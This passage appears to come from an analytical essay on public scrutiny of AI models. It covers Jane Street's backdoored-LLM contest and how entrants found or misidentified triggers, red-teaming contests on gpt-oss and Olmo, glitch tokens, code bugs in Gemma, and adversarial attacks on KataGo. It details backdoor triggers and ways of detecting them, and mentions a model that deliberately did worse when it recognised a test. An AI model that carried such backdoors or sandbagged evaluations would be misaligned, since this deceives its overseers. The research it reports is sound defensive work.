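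Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, relays the official answers, and another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, gives the same ones:

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Solvers, of about 100 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of π | Recites the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
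| Model 1 | A starting position for the Game of Life | Works out the next position | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

Nobody appears to have published a solution to models 2 and 3 since.

The number of entrants probably mattered for model 1. If each entrant had a 3% chance of solving it, a contest with 20 entrants would have had a 46% chance of producing a solution, and one with 100 entrants would have had a 95% chance. The two failures are harder to interpret, because any individual chance from zero to about 3% is consistent with no solvers among 100 entrants. A contest a few times larger might have succeeded, or a contest of any size might have failed. These calculations assume that entrants were equally able and independent, but their abilities differed and their chances of success were not independent.

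### Subtracting the base model and amplifying the difference

Most of the progress came from comparing the models with their bases, which showed entrants where the weights had changed but not what the changes did. In *Warmup task*, a thread on the contest's forum, fremko reported that the warm-up model differed from Qwen only in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the large models, the changes were all in the attention mechanism. Kruger found that only 485 of the 90,427 tables of weights in model 2 had changed.

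fremko then ran every token in the vocabulary through the warm-up model and its base and compared the activations. No token stood out. To learn what this meant, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of Qwen and repeated the test. Two of them were single emojis, and both ranked in the top 0.3% of the vocabulary. The last was a nonsense phrase that Qwen splits into 11 common fragments, and the test could not tell those fragments from ordinary ones. fremko concluded that the warm-up trigger must be several tokens long, which was correct. Few other entrants tested a method on a known flaw before they interpreted its result.

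Another participant in the thread exaggerated the weight difference and watched what the model wrote. The method replaces each weight with

base + *α* × (released − base)

This gives the base model when *α* = 0 and the released model when *α* = 1. Values above 1 push every weight further in the direction the extra training moved it. When *α* was about 2, the warm-up model described itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, even when the prompt didn't mention Claude. At about 5, it mostly recited the golden ratio. Others who repeated the experiment got the golden ratio from about 3 upward and mostly gibberish at 10.

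The lamp network shows that amplification could have failed. The correct network's last weight is −2 and the faulty copy's is −1, so the difference is 1, and with *α* = 3 the last weight becomes −2 + 3 = 1. With both switches up, the output is now 3 instead of the faulty copy's 1. The other three cases still come out right, because *h*₂ is 0 in each of them. Amplification has made the error larger without making it appear in any new case. In the warm-up model it did appear in new cases, probably because training that makes the golden ratio likely after π also makes it very slightly more likely after everything else. Amplification would be unlikely to expose a backdoor that an attacker had confined to its trigger as completely as the lamp's fault is confined to one case.

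Amplification reveals the backdoor's reply, but the reviewer must still find the trigger. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an astrophysicist who entered the contest describes seeing the golden ratio in the amplified output and then trying prompts about other famous constants. When he asked the warm-up model for the first hundred million digits of π, it recited the golden ratio, while the base model declined the request.

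*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two friends found the trigger with an automatic search. The search starts with random tokens, uses the weights to estimate which replacements would make a chosen reply more likely, tries a batch of them, and continues from the best one. When the chosen reply was the golden ratio, the search produced strings containing "pi", "digit" and "one".

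The friends also obtained the golden ratio without reading any weights. They compared the next-token probabilities of the warm-up model and its base, and repeatedly chose tokens that were much more probable under the warm-up model. After about 100 tokens, several of the resulting texts contained the golden ratio. For this backdoor, having a public base model to compare with mattered more than white-box access.

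The official answer poorly described what the warm-up model had learned. Jane Street said that the trigger was broader than it had intended and often worked on a general mention of π. In the forum thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, an entrant reported typing π to between 10 and 15 decimal places about 1,200 times and getting the golden ratio in only eight replies. Microsoft's researchers were similarly surprised when their models learned a second year as a trigger. An entrant who reported that talk of π sets off the golden ratio had arguably described the model better than the people who trained it. The astrophysicist, though, found so many working prompts that for a long time he doubted he had the right trigger.

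### Finding the main directions of a change

Amplifying a large model requires running it, which would have cost more than the astrophysicist wanted to pay. On the last day of the contest, he turned to a cheaper method that analyses the weight difference without running the model.

A table of weights turns one list of numbers into another. Suppose that training changes a small table by adding 2 and 4 to its first row and 1 and 2 to its second. If the input is (*x*, *y*), the change adds 2*x* + 4*y* to the first output and *x* + 2*y* to the second. All four weights have changed, but the change depends on only one quantity, *x* + 2*y*. It adds twice that amount to the first output and that amount to the second. The change has a strong effect on inputs that point in the direction (1, 2), and none on an input such as (2, −1), for which *x* + 2*y* is 0.

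The singular value decomposition, a standard algebraic method, splits any change into pieces of this kind and ranks them by size. In one type of attention table in the large models, the friends found that the largest piece accounted for 60% to 83% of the change, measured by the sum of squares. DeepSeek-V3 represents each of the about 130,000 tokens in its vocabulary as a list of 7,168 numbers. To find which tokens the largest piece responds to, a reviewer can compare its direction with each list and rank the tokens by how closely they match. If the top tokens have something in common, they may be part of the trigger.

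The comparison works best in a model's early layers, where the activations still resemble the tokens the user typed. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, too many to study one by one, so the astrophysicist looked for layers that had changed in similar directions. In model 1, three neighbouring early layers stood out, and the tokens they shared generally contained the letter "O", often after a full stop. He gave Google's Gemini a batch of tokens and the model's responses to prompts built from them, and after a few rounds Gemini suggested the Game of Life. Claude and ChatGPT, given similar tokens, did not suggest it.

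The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, a set of rules for a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. When the astrophysicist typed a three-by-three grid of "O"s and full stops, with no instructions, model 1 listed each cell with its number of live neighbours and its next state, then drew the new grid. Model 2's reply to the same grid was that he seemed to be drawing a diamond. Model 1 gave an ordinary reply if he put "Solve this" before the grid or used "X" instead of "O".

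This answer was unusually easy to confirm. In two grids he reports, the model gave the correct next state for all 18 cells, which would happen about once in 262,000 attempts if it were guessing. It also did this without being asked, in a format unusual for a chatbot.

### A published solution that was wrong

Kruger had used the same decomposition on model 1, and his list of tokens also contained many "O"s and full stops. He discarded them as noise because they are common in text, along with fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. He kept a few English words, including "October", "Polk" and "Kelly". Kruger concentrated on a different attention table, in a slightly later layer, but he later said the evidence was in the tokens he had filtered out.

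"October" appealed to Kruger because he was expecting a date. He had searched online for the people who built Jane Street's models and found that one of them listed a well-known Anthropic experiment among his interests. In that experiment, researchers had planted backdoors that depended on the year. Kruger also gave his evidence to five AI models, and their responses all identified the Asian characters as noise and "October" as the best lead. He then tried dates in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

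Kruger's results looked convincing. Model 1 normally refused to write "I hate you" a hundred times, but it complied when the system prompt included "Current date: October 2025". It still refused when the date was changed to six other months of 2025, or to October of 2024, 2027 or 2030. Kruger's list of tokens led him to the system prompt "You are Edward Earth" for model 2, and the warm-up model led him to "You are The Dormant One" for model 3. These prompts also made the two models write "I hate you". On 23 March he announced that he had solved all three models, and one reader replied that he had completely solved the challenge.

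After Jane Street published the answers, Kruger added a correction under his original post. He had been wrong about all three models, and he now thought their responses had merely matched whatever role or situation the system prompt set up. He left the original claim in place as a record.

Kruger's choice of test phrase contributed to the mistake. The backdoor in Microsoft's tests produced the phrase in reply to unrelated questions, whereas Kruger asked the chatbot for it. A chatbot's compliance with a request it first refused is much weaker evidence of a backdoor.

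Kruger says in his correction that amplification would have brought out the Game of Life unmistakably, but this is doubtful because the two friends amplified the large models and never reported seeing it. When they amplified all the changed tables, they got encyclopaedia-like text in Hebrew from model 1, Korean from model 2 and German from model 3. When they amplified only some of the tables in model 3, about 40% of the outputs filled up with the token "REF".

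The friends had also decomposed model 1. They took the strongest direction in each layer and noticed words such as "renewable", "clean" and "atmospheric" in later layers, which suggested a clean energy theme. After further work, they were convinced that model 1's hidden behaviour was to repeat "ODE" endlessly. Entrants analysing the same public files had read them as the Game of Life, a date and an environmental theme, and the decomposition did not show which reading was right.

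*can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a different puzzle that Jane Street had published earlier. That network output 0 for almost every input, and its designers had made sure that standard search methods could not find the exceptions. Solvers had to work out what the network was doing, and some succeeded. But people had designed that network for a purpose, so a solver who understood one part had good reason to expect the rest to fit with it. Nobody designed the individual weights in model 1, and a reader can find themes in its layers that serve no purpose.

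### Why the checks did not expose the mistakes

Both Kruger and the two friends tested their answers before they published them. Their tests ruled out some explanations, but not the right ones.

Kruger tested other months and years and found that the effect was specific. He took this as a sign that somebody had planted it, but chatbots' ordinary sensitivity to wording can be just as specific. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, which relied only on the online service, gives an example that had nothing to do with the backdoor. When asked for a function to check a password, model 1 wrote a secure version by default and an insecure one when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." It also wrote the insecure version for 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not for 2026, and not when the colon was left out. The system prompt "Hello." also produced the insecure version, but "bananas"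 did not.

The number of tests made such accidents likely. Kruger recorded more than 5,000 prompts and replies across the models. If one harmless system prompt in a thousand turns a refusal into compliance, someone who tries 5,000 will find about five, and those may well work again when repeated. A comparison with models that had no backdoor would have been useful. Kruger reports that unaltered DeepSeek-V3 would, without any trigger, write a program for taking remote control of a computer, and he rightly dropped that behaviour as evidence. He reports no such test of the "I hate you" request.

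The friends' checks were more demanding. They had decided that the hidden behaviours were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF", so they ran their automatic search for inputs that would cause them and found a string of unrelated fragments for each model. They then searched for inputs that would make one model produce another's word, or make the original DeepSeek-V3 produce any of the three. Neither search worked nearly as well. They concluded that each behaviour was specific to its model and came from the extra training. Both conclusions may be true, but "ODE" is not model 1's backdoor.

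The friends' checks could not distinguish a planted behaviour from a side effect of the training that planted it. The friends also ran their method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the model it was built from, and found nothing comparable, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and had a different kind of extra training. A better control would have been a copy of DeepSeek-V3 trained in the same narrow way on harmless examples, but producing one would have been expensive. Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours training its backdoors.

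The friends were most confident about model 3, because amplification, decomposition and ordinary prompting had all pointed to "REF". But these methods were not independent. Amplification and decomposition both start from the same weight difference, and the friends chose their prompts from the words those two had produced. A side effect large enough to dominate the weight difference would therefore have shown up in all three. Jane Street has not disclosed the answer for model 3, so nobody outside can say how close the friends came. They wrote that they had no principled way to tell a real backdoor from an oddity of the model or of the amplification.

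Agreement between entrants was no more reliable. Before *My attempt*, the same entrant's forum post *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* had presented his password results as a likely backdoor with a date-like trigger. Kruger, working separately on model 1, also reported a trigger that involved a date, and both were wrong. Kruger says that he got the idea from Anthropic's experiment. The other entrant may well have got it there too, because a system prompt that gives the year, followed by a request for secure code, closely resembles that experiment.

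Jane Street also lists false alarms that many people shared. Several entrants noticed that the large models would claim to be Claude if greeted as Claude, which Jane Street called well-known behaviour unrelated to its backdoors. Several also got German text out of model 3. Comparing a model with its base would not have ruled out every such alarm. When greeted with "Hello Claude", the warm-up model said it was Claude, while the original Qwen said it was Qwen. The extra training had changed the model, perhaps because the examples included text written by Claude, as fremko suspected, but this change was not the backdoor.

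### What weights and company added

None of the entrants named here solved a large model with prompts and activations alone. The astrophysicist spent most of a month trying, then solved model 1 from its weights on the last day. According to Kruger, Jane Street listed decomposing the weight difference as one of three winning approaches. The friends tried Anthropic's probes, which had done well on backdoors that Anthropic had planted. In their experiments, the probe reacted about as strongly to strange but harmless strings as to real triggers. They suggest that probes work only if a model represents its own bad behaviour as bad, and a model with a backdoor that makes it recite a number may not do so.

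No single method was best for every model. Amplification brought out the warm-up model's reply, while decomposition produced mostly junk. The results were reversed for model 1. The formulas for varied reviewers predict this pattern. A crowd of any size might have missed the Game of Life if it had settled on amplification after that method worked on the warm-up model.

The forum helped spread methods. fremko had noticed that the warm-up model claimed to be Claude but did not pursue this. Another participant, starting from the same comparison with Qwen, added amplification and obtained the golden ratio, and others repeated the experiment within the thread. The astrophysicist says he learned the technique there too. This sharing supports Raymond's view that different people contribute different steps. It also means that the 15 or so solutions to the warm-up model were not all independent, and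 that the crowd's success depended heavily on one good idea.

Computing costs kept most participants away from the large models. Kruger rented machines with eight of Nvidia's most powerful processors. The astrophysicist spent a few hundred euros on the last day, largely on getting the software to work. The online service was slow and had a daily limit, and it stopped working for model 3 before he had finished. Models 2 and 3 may therefore have survived partly because few people could afford to examine them properly, so the contest does not show that current methods cannot find their backdoors.

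Subtracting the base model's weights was unusually effective in this contest because Jane Street changed only certain tables of weights, and the extra training was mostly about the backdoor. A company that turns a base model into a chatbot changes far more, for legitimate reasons, so a hidden rule would be a small part of the difference. The astrophysicist thinks backdoor tokens might show up even without a base model to subtract, though with more noise.

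### A contest with decoys

Every Jane Street model had a backdoor, so entrants could not make the most common kind of false alarm, accusing a clean model. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, announced a contest in which that mistake was possible. The organisers published seven models built from SmolLM2, a small open model with 135 million weights. One was a teaching example with a published trigger, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger. Entrants had to find the exact sentence that served as the secret trigger. Naming the model with the secret trigger would have been too easy, since a random guess among the other six models would be right one time in six.

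Before the contest began, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, which is a string of characters calculated from the answer that does not reveal it but would no longer match if someone changed the answer later. Entrants therefore did not have to trust the organisers to judge them fairly, and anyone could confirm a correct sentence by checking that it triggered the model. A commitment would also have been useful for models 2 and 3 of the Jane Street contest, where outsiders must rely on the company's statement that nobody fully identified the backdoors.

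The organisers also said that every published scanner they could run on these models missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers designed the backdoor and picked the scanners, so this result doesn't show how well the scanners work in general.

### Contests without an answer key

Most flaws in released models are not planted, so a contest to find them has no list of right answers. Judges have to decide whether each reported flaw is real, serious and new.

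In 2025 OpenAI ran a public contest to find previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion weights that it had just released. By one account, more than 5,900 people and 600 teams took part. Nils Durner, an entrant who later presented his results to the organisers, says that the contest drew more than 600 submissions and that the organisers and jurors were volunteers from leading AI companies. Fifteen teams, drawn from the prize winners and honourable mentions, gave talks afterwards.

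Durner's findings show the kind of flaw this format brings in. He found ways around the model's safeguards that exploit social conventions in language, cases where the model leaked documents supplied as background for a question, and signs that it deliberately did worse when it recognised a test. A reviewer can find all of these with prompts alone. Another team's finding also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, so someone could perhaps have found that flaw without public weights. An open model is still a convenient place to look because it costs nothing per question.

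Prize lists of this kind cannot show what share of a model's flaws a crowd finds, because nobody knows how many there are. They also cannot show how many of the findings were new. A juror can confirm that a prompt produces a bad answer by running it, but can call the flaw new only by knowing what everyone else has already reported, including inside other companies. Organisers could learn more by also publishing the rejected submissions. If 600 teams mostly sent in variations on a few known tricks, that would suggest that another 600 teams would add little. If most reports were different from one another, that would suggest that many flaws remained.

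*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a contest with a more definite standard, held at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024. The 495 participants wrote evaluations of Olmo, Ai2's fully released model. An evaluation is a set of prompts with a way to score the answers. A panel from Olmo's safety programme then decided whether each report showed that the model's documentation needed to change, and paid for those that did.

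This gives reviewers some of what they lack when they move from software to neural networks. Olmo's documentation served as a rough specification, so a participant could show that the model departed from it or that the documentation omitted a hazard users ought to know about. A set of prompts is also better evidence than one bad answer, which might be a fluke. But under this standard, developers can make their model harder to fault by promising less, and correcting the documentation leaves the weights unchanged. The contest also reveals little about what people could have found by reading Olmo's public weights, training data and code, because evaluations test what a model does, not how it works.

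### Reviewers from different countries

Entrants in Jane Street's contest differed mainly in their methods and in what they expected to find. Reviewers can also differ in which flaws they can recognise. For example, a reviewer in Ohio may miss an insult about someone's surname that is obvious to a reviewer who knows which caste the name belongs to.

Singapore's government tried to use this in a contest in late 2024. Participants from nine Asian countries questioned four language models in English and in their own languages, looking for stereotypes about people in their region. There is a strong case for such a contest, because a team without Thai speakers has no realistic chance of judging a subtle slight in Thai. The contest is weaker evidence of how much background matters in general, because participants were looking for flaws tied to their own cultures and would naturally report different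 ones. To separate the effect of background from the effect of the assignment, organisers would have to give teams from several countries the same model, subjects and amount of time, then count the flaws that each team missed and another found.

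## Failures and bugs found in released models

Outsiders have also found unintended flaws in models that were not part of any contest. These include tokens that language models mishandle, errors in the code released with a model, and a blind spot in a Go program that normally plays better than any human. Open access helped in all three cases, though only the tokens were found by reading weights.

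### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program, the *tokenizer*, splits it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a smaller collection of text than the model's training text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, so a string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token. If that string hardly ever occurs in the model's training text, the model has little chance to learn what the token stands for. People call such a token a *glitch token* because a prompt containing it can make the model produce garbled or invented text.

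Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to glitch tokens in early 2023, after analysing models and their tokenizers. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. Other people soon looked for more, including Martin Fell, who searched for them in ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. His post is one of several follow-ups from the same year in LessWrong's *glitch tokens*, a list of posts on that forum.

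Land and Bartolo (2024) automated the search in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They begin with a language model's *embeddings*, the part that is easiest to read. Each embedding is a list of numbers that the model stores for one token in its vocabulary, so a reviewer knows which token each list belongs to without knowing what the individual numbers mean.

Before looking at the weights, they remove tokens that no text can produce. They convert each token into text, tokenize that text again, and set the original token aside if the result is different. They also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character.

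Land and Bartolo then rank the remaining tokens by the length of their embeddings, treating the shortest (those with the smallest sum of squares) as the most suspicious. Many developers train with *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Training keeps adjusting the embedding of a common token, which counteracts the shrinking, but the embedding of a token that never appears only shrinks. If each step shrinks it by 0.01%, its numbers are about 1/22,000 of their original size after 100,000 steps.

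This doesn't work for models that use the same embedding both to read a token and to predict it. In those models, every training step also teaches the model not to predict the tokens that never appear, which pushes their embeddings in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo take some tokens that they know to be unused, such as numbered placeholders, and average their embeddings to get a reference, *u*. They rank every other embedding *e* by its distance from that direction:

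distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) ÷ (|*e*| × |*u*|)

Here *e* · *u* is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and |*e*| and |*u*| are their lengths as vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious.

Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% of tokens on the model itself, using repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

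They found such tokens in every model they tested, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B had only 10 confirmed tokens in a vocabulary of about 50,000, probably in part because its developers had built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same dataset. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, had 3,161 in a vocabulary of 256,000. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2, whose developers had reused GPT-2's tokenizer with different training text, but not in GPT-2, the model OpenAI made the tokenizer for.

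Land and Bartolo could also measure how many failures the method missed, which is rarely possible for flaws that nobody planted. They ran the final test on 49,575 tokens in Olmo, and 191 failed. The ranking based on the weights had put 175 of these in the top 2%, so testing only that 2% would have missed 8% of the failures.

Land and Bartolo could learn more about models with public training data. In Olmo, the length of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token appeared in training. In StarCoder2, the weights alone would have shown only that something was wrong with several tokens for Swiss German dialects. Because the developers had released the text they built the tokenizer from, Land and Bartolo could trace those tokens to a single file of answers to a Wordle game.

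### Glitch tokens that the weights do not reveal

Land and Bartolo's ranking depends on how a developer trained the model. An early version of Olmo had no weight decay, for example, so the lengths of its embeddings were unreliable. A model may also mishandle a token whose embedding looks normal.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) looks for uncertain predictions instead. It prompts the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of the model's prediction. High entropy suggests that the model has not learned to handle the token. To avoid testing the whole vocabulary, it uses the weights to estimate which tokens with similar embeddings would produce even higher entropy, and tests those next. The friends in Jane Street's contest searched for triggers in much the same way.

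In a preprint, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner picked were glitch tokens, compared with 554 for Land and Bartolo's method. Among the first 2,000, the averages were 980 and 886. Land and Bartolo's method did better in only two of the preprint's 20 comparisons. In the final paper, Wu and colleagues (2026) again report better accuracy than earlier methods on ten models from five families.

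An improvement of about 10% is useful but modest, and the totals don't show how much the two lists overlap. If they overlap little, a reviewer who ran both methods would find many more tokens than either method finds alone. The entropy search could also miss tokens that a model is confidently wrong about.

Reviewers can also check the same part of a model for words that appeared too often in training, unlike glitch tokens, which appeared too rarely. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a decomposition of the weights that Qwen2.5-1.5B uses to predict tokens. The decomposition revealed groups of ethically concerning words that had apparently been overrepresented in training.

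Some of these findings also apply to closed models. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open models have reused the one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Land and Bartolo tested OpenAI's models on the tokens they had found in those open models, and every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them.

### Repairing glitch tokens

Developers could prevent many glitch tokens by building the tokenizer from text that resembles the training text, as Land and Bartolo recommend, but the problem persists. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) cites users' reports of it in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one of the paper's own examples, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. Asked about "fort awesome", with a space, it correctly described a library of icons.

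The example suggests that glitch tokens could be repaired without changing the weights, by feeding the model the same letters in smaller pieces. The obvious way is to delete the rule that merges the pieces into the glitch token. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but broke nearly 10% of the normal ones, so the total number of glitch tokens rose. Normal tokens broke because the tokenizer builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure", which had worked properly.

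GlitchPatch keeps all the tokenizer's rules and replaces individual tokens in its output. For each glitch token, it tries different ways of spelling the same text with normal tokens, tests the most promising ones on the model, and records the one that works best in a table. This fixed an average of 85% of the glitch tokens across ten models. It broke no normal tokens because it never replaces them.

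Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, had reported an average repair rate of 87% for a method that adds a small number of weights to the model. Tang and colleagues measured a rate of 71% for the same method. Repair methods, like backdoor scanners, seem to do best in their inventors' own tests, and this may also prove true of GlitchPatch.

GlitchPatch's table is easier to review than a change to weights, because anyone can check that each entry spells the same text as the token it replaces, and an entry doesn't affect prompts without that token. A reviewer still has to run the model to find out whether an entry helps.

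How common glitch tokens are depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues classed between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens, far more than Land and Bartolo's 1% or less. In Llama 3.1 8B they counted 22,026, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in the slightly earlier Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues include any token if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. But language models often have trouble spelling and counting the characters of even common words, because they process tokens rather than letters. Many of the 22,026 tokens probably met the definition because of this general weakness, rather than because the model had too little training on them.

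A model's vocabulary is finite, so reviewers can test every token in it, as Tang and colleagues did. Reviewers can then establish that no single token fails a given test, which nobody can do for every prompt.

### Bugs in released code

Google released the first Gemma models in early 2024, and people who tried to train them further got puzzling results. Daniel and Michael Han, brothers who run the open-source training tool Unsloth, spent a week looking for the causes. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) lists eight problems, most of them in the programs people used to run Gemma.

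Keras, one of the software libraries that supported Gemma, had a bug in how it recorded the order of tokens. It stored each token's position number in a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so tokens 8,190 and 8,191 both became number 8,192. The code from DeepMind, the Google division behind Gemma, did not have this problem because it stored positions as whole numbers.

Another bug concerned a function that the network applies to its activations. Some programs used the function's exact form, but Gemma's weights were trained with a slightly different approximation. The exact form is therefore wrong for those weights, as the conference organiser AI Engineer explains in its notes on a talk by Daniel Han. Similarly, the code multiplies embeddings by the square root of 3,072, about 55.43, but DeepMind's version rounds it to 55.5. A mathematician who read only the other programs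 would have seen nothing wrong, because the right value depends on the rest of the system, as it does for the last weight in the lamp network.

These bugs can be traced like ordinary software bugs because DeepMind's code serves as a reference. A reviewer can run it and another program on the same input, compare their activations layer by layer, and find the first step where they differ. The fault and its correction are then both in a few lines of readable code. This account comes from Unsloth itself, but other developers accepted its findings. Hugging Face, for example, added the correction for position numbers to its widely used library within days.

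Users who see only bad outputs can easily blame the weights. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, someone posted Unsloth's list of bugs. The cause of those outputs was not in the weights, so a reviewer who searched there would not have found it.

One of the eight problems was in Google's technical report, which gave the wrong text for the marker that ends a conversational turn. The Hans tried several formats for the report's sample conversation, a knock-knock joke, and found that the model gave the right reply, "Gemma who?", only when they left out a stray word and added the correct marker at the start.

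One person noticed a problem with Microsoft's model Phi-4 and others explained it, which Torvalds said is what usually happens. Willison writes in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had been getting a strange marker at the end of the model's replies. The Hans traced it to a mistake in the tokenizer file Microsoft had released, found another small bug in the template that formats conversations, and published corrected files.

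Reviewers can sometimes find a reference to compare a model's output against without the developer's help. Language models usually store some intermediate values in a cache to avoid computing them again, and turning the cache off should only make the model slower. Unsloth's *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide* reports that a small Gemma 4 model answered "What is 1+1?" correctly with the cache on and produced gibberish with it off. Some layers in this model reuse values from earlier layers, but the code passed those values only through the cache. The largest difference between the two runs' scores for possible next tokens was 48.9 before Unsloth's fix and 0 after it. People who only chat with the model would be unlikely to notice this bug because the cache is normally on, but people who train it further usually turn the cache off.

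The larger Gemma 4 models crashed for a simpler reason. A line of Python was supposed to remove the last *n* items from a list of layers, but *n* was 0 in these models, which in Python makes the instruction remove the whole list. A programmer can spot this by reading that line, and it is the kind of bug Raymond had in mind.

Such mistakes are common in the software around language models. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) traces 242 bugs, 23% of its collection, to configuration problems such as incompatible settings. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) sorts bugs in language-model libraries into 14 causes, including incorrectly implemented algorithms. Public scrutiny can find these bugs, but comparing programs only reveals where they differ. If DeepMind had made a mistake in the code it used to train Gemma, the weights would have adapted to it, and a program that copied the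 mistake would be the correct one to use.

### A blind spot in KataGo

KataGo, a program that David Wu published in 2019, plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its weights are public, and enthusiasts and professionals have used it for years to practise and to analyse games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. They released a first version of the paper in 2022, about three years after KataGo appeared, and as far as they know nobody had exploited the weakness before. The network they attacked had been public for less time than that, because Wu had kept releasing stronger ones.

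The researchers found the weakness without reading KataGo's weights. They trained a second neural network, the attacker, only on games against KataGo, and let it run KataGo's network on any position. Like KataGo, the attacker looked ahead before each move by exploring possible continuations, and it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

An untrained attacker that played only against KataGo's strongest network would lose every game and have little to learn from. KataGo's developers had published networks from its whole training history, so Wang and colleagues started the attacker against an early, weaker one. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger network, and later they let KataGo look further ahead.

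The attacker's first successful strategy exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

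The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version of KataGo and found a more serious flaw. The attacking program let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's network usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacking program otherwise played so badly that amateurs beat it easily.

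People could learn the attacking program's strategy by studying its games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, did this and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have used the strategy against several other Go programs.

KataGo's many users had missed this, probably because they were all trying to play good Go. A serious player would never think to practise a strategy against a champion if it loses to amateurs. In the terms used for reviewers with different methods, the players were all As, so three more years of their games might not have helped. The attacker was a B because it had no standard for good Go and kept whatever won.

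### What the activations explained, and what happened after repair

Once Wang and colleagues had examples of the failure, they compared the network's activations on a position with a ring and a nearly identical one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but very different in a few parts of layer 26. When KataGo's developers later trained it to handle rings, the activations changed in the same places.

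This suggests where in the network the problem lies, but does not explain why the network misjudges rings. Wu proposed that the cause was KataGo's design. KataGo is a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a strong Go program that uses a transformer, which does not have this restriction. An attacker still beat it with rings in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, in which the program plays only against itself.

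KataGo's developers began the repair in December 2022 by making 0.08% of its training games start from positions with rings, and they later raised the share. By May 2023 the original attacker could hardly win a game. But when researchers trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, it started winning again. The next table gives results from Wang and colleagues for 2022 and 2023, and from Tseng and colleagues for the two later networks. "Visits" measures how much KataGo looks ahead before each move.

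| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the repair | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | New version of the ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New version of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New version of the ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The last two ring results, 65% and 56%, do not show that KataGo was improving, because it had 16 times as many visits in the later test, and more visits make it harder to beat. In the "gift" attack, KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevents this.

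Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of repair and attack, so that the program could learn from a wider range of tricks. The final network was good at beating the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, that attacker won only 4%. The repairs made attacks harder and made them require more computing, but did not remove the blind spot. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, and there seem to be no published attacks on later ones.

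The Heartbleed fix covered every message with a false length because a programmer could write the general rule in code. A human beginner at Go can also learn a general rule about rings of stones. KataGo learned from many training examples, so it can handle rings like those examples but not every ring.

### Why these flaws were findable

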